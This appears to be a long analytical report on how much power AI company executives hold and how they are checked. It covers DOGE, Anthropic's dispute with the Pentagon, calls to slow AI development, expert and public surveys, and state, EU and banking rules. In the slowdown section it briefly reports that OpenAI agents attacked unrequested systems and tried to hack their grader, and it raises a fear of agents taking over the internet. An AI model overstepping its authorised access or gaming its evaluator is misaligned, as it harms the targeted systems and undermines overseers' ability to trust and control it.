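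People linked to DOGE entered a series of agencies, gained access to payment and personnel systems, and pressed officials to cancel contracts and dismiss staff. The clearest example is the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which spent roughly $40 billion a year on foreign aid. Musk wrote in early February that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". By March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had cancelled 83% of its programmes.

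A study in *The Lancet* projected that the cuts could lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure depends on a statistical model and on the assumption that nobody replaces the money. Musk said in March that no one had died because of the pause in aid, and Rubio also denied that the cuts had killed people.

Several people could have stopped Musk. Congress had created USAID by law and funded it, but its Republican majority did not object. A federal judge, Theodore Chuang, ruled on 18 March that Musk had probably exercised power that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, partly because officials such as Rubio had approved the main decisions. Cabinet secretaries were more effective. After some quarrelled with Musk, Trump told them in early March that they, not Musk, were in charge of their staff.

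Musk's influence then faded quickly. The law limited him to 130 days of work a year as a temporary employee, Tesla's quarterly profit had fallen by 71%, and he left at the end of May. In June he attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided the government could not do without most of them. By November the government's personnel chief was saying that DOGE no longer existed as a central organisation.

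It is hard to say how much of this Musk caused. He had talked of saving $2 trillion, but DOGE claimed $175 billion in savings by the time he left. Journalists found many errors in its list of savings, and total federal spending rose that year. The civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth during 2025, but the cuts continued after he left.

The episode is the closest any AI executive has come to holding state power. An elected president gave him that power and later withdrew it. The danger in such an arrangement depends at least as much on the president as on the executive.

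### Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic began supplying the American military with Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work, in March 2025. Its terms of use always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Department of Defense asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

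Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an enemy might sabotage military systems, or he might use another law to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth then told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

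Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. This argument about power concentration is serious because, if one company's model becomes essential to an army, its chief executive can influence a war that nobody elected him to run, as Musk could in Ukraine. MeriTalk reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same point in April, when he wrote that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

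The evidence in the California case does not support much of it. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, alter a model once the military had installed it, or shut it down. Anthropic's restrictions were contractual, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, did allege something resembling a veto. He stated that in December Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Had the department accepted, an executive might have had to answer a request like the one Musk received about Sevastopol.

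CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"* reported that Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that most of them were illegal, concluding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her reasons included an email that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could also ban its contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

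But Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the second in an appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court refused in April to suspend that designation, citing the risk of interfering during a military conflict, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered necessary.

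The two courts disagreed about the law more than about Anthropic's conduct. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, requires only a reasonable fear that the product might fail, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice as well. The two courts did read one fact differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after installation, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that reasoning, almost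 any company that trains its own models could be a risk.

After the September ruling, the latest in the case, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October for a rehearing (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has overturned three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. Until it does, the military can keep Claude out of its contracts, though other agencies may use it.

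The state therefore punished the executive without changing his mind. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the two restrictions remain. By April, several government agencies were nonetheless working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws.

### Who could do without whom

Formal rank predicted these outcomes poorly. OpenAI's directors were Altman's superiors and lost to him, while Musk had no formal authority in Washington and helped to dismantle an agency. Knowing which side had an alternative is a better guide. OpenAI's staff could go to Microsoft, but the directors could not find another 700 people who knew how to build the company's models. Ukraine had no other satellite network of the same size. The Pentagon could ban Anthropic because it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

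When Trump and Musk quarrelled, Trump could easily replace Musk as an adviser and did so, but he did not replace SpaceX, which would have been harder. An executive who loses a political fight may therefore keep most of his power if the government still needs what his company makes.

This suggests that competition among AI developers limits their executives' power, but mostly for the benefit of customers. It let the Pentagon bypass Amodei. It did not help the women whose photographs Grok altered, because they were not choosing between chatbots. It also helped Altman's staff defeat his board. Competition can constrain an executive whether or not the executive is right. If the Pentagon could replace any supplier that objected to mass surveillance with one that did not, competition would shift power from executives to the state.

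### Would another leader have acted differently?

The conduct of rivals and colleagues gives some idea of what a replacement would have done in each episode.

| Episode | What limited the executive | Would a different leader probably have acted otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The board, until staff and Microsoft reversed its decision | Yes on candour, if the directors' account is right; probably not on the pace of releases |
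| Starlink, 2022 | Nobody at the time; later, a Pentagon contract | Unclear over Crimea; yes over Kherson, if the order was real |
| Grok, from 2025 | Publicity, then regulators | Yes on the political instructions; less clearly on image safeguards |
| US government, 2025 | The president and cabinet, with little help from the courts | Yes on the speed and methods; probably not on the aim of cutting government |
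| Anthropic, 2026 | The state, which one court restrained and another supported | Yes if the leader came from a rival; probably not if he or she came from inside Anthropic |

The evidence is strongest for Grok. No other leading developer has repeatedly adjusted a chatbot's politics after its owner complained in public. But companies without a dominant owner also release models with political distortions they didn't intend. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms, after staff had tuned it to show diverse groups. Sundar Pichai called the results unacceptable, and Google suspended the feature. An organisation can distort a model's answers through a process that no one person directs, so replacing Musk would reduce this risk but not remove it.

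Musk's habit of deciding alone led him both to send Starlink terminals to Ukraine and to restrict their use, so a comparison with a more conventional chief executive has to include both decisions. Such an executive would probably have asked Washington before restricting an army's communications, but might also have asked before sending the terminals, at a time when days mattered.

The best evidence that Musk mattered at USAID is that Project 2025, a set of plans for Trump's return that conservative groups published before the election, called for a smaller and more obedient agency but did not propose to abolish it. However, Trump and Rubio approved what Musk did, and either could have stopped it.

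Whether Anthropic would have refused the Pentagon under a different chief executive depends on who replaced Amodei. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater". Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, so the companies may differ more in their leaders than in their staff. But Amodei's six co-founders left OpenAI with him to build a more cautious company, and none of them has publicly disagreed with his refusal.

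Amodei's refusal may have both lowered and raised the risk of power concentration, since it kept a tool of mass surveillance from the state but also involved a private company judging what the state may do. The government could get round the refusal fairly easily by buying elsewhere, whereas people under AI surveillance could not easily escape it. Amodei's use of power therefore looks less dangerous than the power he refused to supply, at least while Anthropic has competitors.

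### Conflicts that nobody sees

These five episodes are a poor sample of what executives do, because most uses of power don't become public. Each of these did because someone resisted, leaked or sued, or because millions of people could see the result.

Suppose the chief executives of two companies each propose 100 things over several years that a careful board ought to stop. The first executive quietly drops 70 after a director speaks to him, nobody objects to 20, and ten become open conflicts, of which he wins six. The second drops ten, nobody objects to 80, and he also wins six of ten open conflicts. Newspaper readers would see the same record at both companies, six wins in ten open conflicts, even though the first executive got his way 26 times and the second 86 times.

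Mark Zuckerberg has more formal control than Sam Altman ever had at OpenAI, but Meta's directors have never tried to dismiss him, so he supplies no case of this kind. That doesn't show that he is well supervised or harmless, because looking only at tested cases misses power that no one has challenged. Bachrach and Baratz found the same weakness in Dahl's test for a ruling elite, which relied on disputes over actual decisions.

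Musk appears in three of the five episodes, but he is over-represented for reasons that have little to do with risk. He announces his intentions on a social network he owns, he has several companies, and journalists often write about him. A secretive executive who made the same decisions would be much harder to study.

Another problem is the delay before evidence appears. Reuters reported the alleged Kherson order almost three years after the event. The details of Sutskever's accusations became public about two years after the dismissal, and only because a rival took OpenAI to court. If OpenAI's staff had accepted the board's decision, or if Altman had settled the matter privately with the directors, the 52 pages might never have become public.

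## What executives, experts and the public say

Most conflicts inside AI companies stay private, so outsiders often have to judge executives by what they say in public. These statements are better evidence of what executives want people to believe than of what they believe themselves, unless making them goes against their interests. Surveys show what experts or the public think about powerful people, but few respondents have ever watched those people make a decision.

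### Amodei on companies and fortunes

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranked the actors he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include his own industry. He wrote that companies have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to "brainwash". But he noted that they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or look very suspicious.

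This ranking does not list individuals separately, but one of the remedies concerns them. Amodei suggested that companies publicly promise not to let "single individuals" use large amounts of computing power "in unaccountable ways". The chief executive is usually the person best placed to use it that way, so the promise would mean little unless someone else could see what he was doing and stop him.

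Amodei also feared that people with enormous fortunes could control government policy once the economy no longer needed everyone else's work. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output, which would be $600 billion today, and Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei imagined AI doing a quarter of the economy's $60 trillion of labour for a fifth of what people are paid. That would bring in $3 trillion a year, which he thought could support a valuation of $30 trillion. If one company were worth that much, anybody who owned more than 3.3% of it would be a trillionaire. At that valuation, each of Anthropic's founders, who own about 1.4% of the company, would have $420 billion, or $84 billion after giving away the 80% they have promised.

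He proposed higher taxes on the rich and wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The taxes would cost him money, so his support for them is stronger evidence of sincerity than his support for chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In February Dario Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that there was "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) also quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating. If chance put these people in charge, nobody chose them for their judgement, which is a reason to scrutinise them but does not show that someone else would have decided differently. Amodei denied that his warnings were marketing and said they were not in Anthropic's commercial interest. That is hard to check, since a reputation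 for caution may attract some customers and put off others.

### Altman and Zuckerberg on access

In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold power in a decentralised way. Two months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist added individuals, writing in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company, that they did not want "power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave nobody else a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

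Altman has said that a person, and not only a company, could hold too much power. His main remedy is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which would also give OpenAI many customers. In April he cited the goal of shared prosperity to explain why OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was still relatively small. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that he left out another way to spread power, having many competing providers.

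Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electricity that reached American towns in the 1920s. The comparison also shows that access doesn't bring control, since a household with electricity can run any appliance it likes but has no say in how the power company is run. If one company supplied everybody's personal AGI, its chief executive could change how all of them behaved, just as a change to Grok's prompt reached every user at once.

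Publishing a model's weights gives other people more control, because the company cannot later alter their copies. TechRadar contrasts Altman's emphasis on liberty with Amodei's emphasis on safety, and reports that OpenAI has published the weights of two models and Anthropic has published none. But OpenAI keeps the weights of its strongest models private.

Altman wants more than access to AI. He wrote that democratic processes should settle key decisions about it, and he and Pachocki supported an international organisation that could help slow development when necessary. They did not explain how either could overrule OpenAI's chief executive. They also expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its researchers. If that made the researchers easier to replace, it would weaken one of the main checks on Altman.

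Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, made a similar case for wide distribution in a July 2025 essay, *Personal Superintelligence*. He contrasted giving people their own AI with directing it centrally to automate all valuable work. He also predicted that people's main computers would become glasses that pick up what their owner sees and hears, a type of product Meta sells.

Each man's remedy suits his company. Anthropic, which has published no model weights, would gain from limits on who can get powerful AI, while OpenAI and Meta, which have huge consumer audiences, would gain from giving it to everyone. The men may still be sincere, because people also build companies around what they already believe. None of their remedies would make it easier to remove a chief executive.

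### The call to slow down

In January, Amodei called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

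His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's.

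Amodei may have been following his staff as much as leading them when he called for a slowdown. In July, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, some of them senior executives, had already asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned days before Amodei's essay and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

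Altman and Musk endorsed the call the same day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that some of this support involved little commitment. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", while Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Demis Hassabis said that "the details need working through" but the direction was correct, according to Hindustan Times. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

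President Trump rejected the idea within days. He called the executives' concerns a "hoax" and said the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)), so he was proposing to rely on one person's judgement, his own. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission.

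Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, and by 30 November it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. That day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models and suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

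A chief executive could thus change his own company's schedule and win public support from rivals within hours, but could not make the president agree. The ability to win rivals' support may deserve more attention than it got. If the heads of five or six companies could set the pace of AI development among themselves, they would be deciding for everybody else, even if they chose caution. Amodei's wish for government involvement partly answers this concern.

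### Whose interest would a slowdown serve?

The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but still objects to trusting him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which he thought was winning the AI race, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling the company's shares to the public.

Karpf's best argument is about Anthropic's evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned the same, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. Amodei named the research group METR as a possible evaluator, but Karpf quotes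 the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

An evaluator of this kind can find and report a problem but cannot stop a release. Its reports are still useful, because a board or regulator cannot act on a problem it doesn't know about. They act as a check only if someone with power over the chief executive acts on them. Amodei has asked for a law that would make the arrangement compulsory, which would meet part of Karpf's objection.

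Self-interest can explain almost any position, however. A company might want a slowdown to protect its lead or to catch up. Sacks suggested another motive, fear of lawsuits if a model caused a damaging cyberattack. An executive who opposed a slowdown would have an obvious interest too. The six-week delay is better evidence than these guesses, because Anthropic presumably gave something up by waiting. The delay is short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped a slowdown would provide.

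### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy.

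They did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as before, and again assuming that both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for the four risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Carrying on as before | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
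| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive races between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The differences in the first column could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralisation is 12% to 25%. The second column suggests that experts thought power centralisation was harder to reduce than racing. Pragmatic efforts cut the estimated probability by about two-fifths for power centralisation and by more than half for racing. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and that technical measures alone would not easily reverse this.

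All the experts also chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

These ratings are beliefs, and they are probably more pessimistic than average. Some participants nominated themselves, each rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as power concentration, so someone worried mainly about inequality could have given it a high score.

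The survey's definition of the risk does not single out individuals, so its results cannot distinguish a chief executive from his company. When experts judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk, they chose among seven types of actor, including developers, users and governance bodies. They gave developers of general-purpose AI some of the highest ratings, but were not asked whether that responsibility lay with the chief executive, the board or the staff.

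### What the public thinks of the people in charge

Polls show widespread distrust of AI companies and of the governments meant to supervise them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These figures are too close to show which the public trusts less, and they measure confidence in different tasks.

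The public also seems to favour caution. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Amodei was therefore asking for something fairly popular when Trump turned him down.

Polls that name famous executives usually ask only whether people like them. In a Pew survey of 5,086 American adults in early 2025, 54% had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67% had one of Zuckerberg. Musk was working for Trump at the time, and most Republicans liked him while most Democrats did not, so his rating reflects a good deal of partisanship. A person can also dislike Zuckerberg and still think that Meta would behave the same way under anyone else.

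Some polls ask about executives as a group. In 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. Respondents may have objected to self-regulation rather than to the executives, and many would probably have given the same answer about "technology companies".

The public relations firm Edelman asks about institutions and their leaders separately, though not about AI. In its 2025 survey of more than 33,000 people in 28 countries, 62% trusted business to do what is right, but 68% worried that business leaders were deliberately misleading people. The figures for government were 52% and 69%. Trust in business and government differed by ten points, while worry about their leaders was almost the same, so people may well judge leaders and institutions differently. But the two questions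 measure different attitudes, and the same person can trust an institution to do right and worry that its leaders mislead people.

A pollster could address the question more directly by splitting a sample at random. Half of the respondents would estimate the chance that OpenAI causes serious harm in the next five years under Altman, and the other half would estimate it under an experienced outsider with the same powers. The difference between the two averages would show how much risk people think Altman adds or removes. None of these surveys asked a question like this about Altman or any other executive.

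## Whether rules examine people or organisations

Pollsters have rarely asked people to judge AI executives separately from their companies, and legislators have made little distinction between the two either. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. None of these laws requires a chief executive to pass a test, sign a statement or pay a fine.

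### Three American state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids misleading statements about these risks, and if a chief executive makes one, the company owes the penalty.

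Individual leaders appear only in the part of the law about whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on serious safety incidents report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it. This is a sensible rule, but the officers who do receive it may owe their jobs to the accused. Employees can also report to the state attorney general or a federal authority. If they sue over retaliation and show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have treated them the same way without the report.

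The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such protections but adds a public register of developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A private company must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one must list only those with 50% or more.

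These thresholds could easily miss the people in control. As long as OpenAI is private, its list would include the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, if their stakes are still close to their 2025 levels. It would not include Sam Altman, who received no shares. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta, so he would appear on Meta's list only if the state counted his votes as ownership.

New York legislators came close to making specific people responsible for compliance. In January 2026, Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* listed a duty to designate senior staff for this role. The final version, which the governor signed in March according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, instead calls for three contacts to answer the state's questions. These contacts need not have any power over the chief executive.

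National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. The department already judges the character and fitness of people who want to run or control banks in New York, and it requires the top executives of firms it supervises to sign an annual statement about cybersecurity. It therefore has experience examining individuals, but the legislature has not told it to examine the heads of AI companies.

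The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest into how a company makes decisions. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to assess their internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for the safety framework (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could therefore ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release that the chief executive wanted. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days, though it can redact parts (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

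All three laws define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, and the definition leaves out most of what people fear from a power-seeking executive. It requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". If a chief executive directed a model to break into a government's computers, there would be human oversight, so the attack would not count under that last part of the definition. The attack would still be a crime, but these laws would not have required the company to prepare for it.

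The laws also require developers to protect unreleased models from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders, but this may not stop an executive who has the power to authorise them.

### Europe's AI Act and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. A provider can be an individual, but every leading developer is a company. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $200 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $6 billion. That is far more than any of the three states can demand, but shareholders would still pay it.

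A code of practice that accompanies the Act deals more directly with individuals. It asks developers to make particular managers responsible for the most serious risks and a board committee or similar body responsible for oversight. Nobody outside the company has to approve the managers it chooses. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

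On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the signatories. The executives signed in person but made promises only about their companies. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes "every company" responsible for developing its own technology safely.

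Trump called the accord morally binding, but according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish what the auditors find. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

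The board committee is the part of the accord most likely to restrain a chief executive, but it is weakest at companies where the chief executive has the most power. At Meta and SpaceX, committee members could meet the usual legal definition of independence, by having no job at the company and no business with it, and still lose their seats for disagreeing with the chief executive whose votes elect them.

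| Rule | Who pays if a company breaks it | Where individual leaders appear |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer, up to $1 million per violation | They receive employees' reports, unless a report accuses them |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer, up to $1 million at first and $3 million after that | The state gets a list of large owners |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer, up to $1 million at first and $3 million after that | Auditors assess the authority of senior safety staff; accused leaders do not see reports |
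| EU AI Act | The provider, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | A voluntary code asks for named responsibilities among managers |
| White House accord | Nobody | Executives signed it for their companies |

### Bankers who need permission

Other industries do examine people. The most developed system is in British banking, where regulators had trouble punishing anyone for the 2008 financial crisis because senior bankers could say that a committee or someone else was responsible for a decision. Only one of the executives who led the bank HBOS to collapse, Peter Cummings, had been fined by the time a parliamentary commission reported in 2013.

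Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, a bank must get regulators' approval before it appoints somebody to a senior post. The regulators consider the candidate's honesty, competence and finances. Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area the manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager, but they have to show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

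British and New York regulators penalised different parties for the same episode at Barclays. In 2016 Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters criticising a man he had hired. British regulators fined Staley himself £642,430, while New York's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee AI developers, fined the bank $15 million. Only the British fine cost Staley money directly, and he kept his job until 2021 despite both penalties.

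Most banks that answered a survey by their regulator in 2020 said the regime had improved behaviour. But they had some reason to please the regulator, and there was no comparison group of similar banks without the regime. Penalties have been rare and often small. In 2023 the former technology chief of the bank TSB had to pay £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked many customers out of their accounts. Cases may be rare because managers have become more careful or because regulators find them hard to prove.

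British bank regulators also examine owners. Anyone who wants to acquire 10% or more of a bank's shares or votes needs the regulators' approval, even if they won't work there. An equivalent rule for AI developers would cover Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who are not executives but together decide who runs Alphabet.

### Signatures, clearances and nuclear screening

After executives at Enron and WorldCom denied knowing about their companies' accounting frauds, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and finance chief to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. A chief executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Nobody assesses the executives' character beforehand, but having to sign is meant to make them ask questions and to make it harder for them to claim later that they knew nothing.

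The first chief executive charged under the law, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but the jury was not convinced that he had known about it. The economists Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem studied a 2002 order requiring the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts, and found that investors hardly reacted to who had signed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the new law companies manipulated their accounting estimates less, but made more business decisions to raise reported profits, such as cutting research. The law changed several things at once, so the signature requirement may not have caused either shift.

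An AI version would have the chief executive certify before each release that the company had followed its own safety framework and that the board had seen all the test results. The accounting research suggests, by analogy, that some executives might then take their risks in areas that required no certification, perhaps by using a dangerous model inside the company for longer.

An American defence contractor needs a security clearance for itself as well as for many of its staff. It cannot get its own unless its most senior manager, board chair and security officers are cleared. Investigators look into these people's finances, foreign contacts, criminal records and drug use, and interview people who know them. The government therefore already examines at least one AI executive, Elon Musk. He has said that after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018 he agreed, at NASA's request, to three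 years of random drug tests, and that none of them found anything.

Security clearance is meant to establish whether someone will keep secrets, which has little to do with whether they will accumulate power. It sometimes fails even to detect spies, as when the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

Screening in nuclear work is stricter and continues after hiring. Workers with unescorted access to American nuclear power plants undergo a background check and a psychological assessment, and each year their employer must carry out enough random drug and alcohol tests to cover half the workforce. Staff with access to nuclear weapons face continuous monitoring, and late in the Cold War the military removed thousands of people a year from such duties. In 2014, however, the Air Force found that about 90 missile officers who had passed the screening had cheated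 on proficiency tests or known about the cheating.

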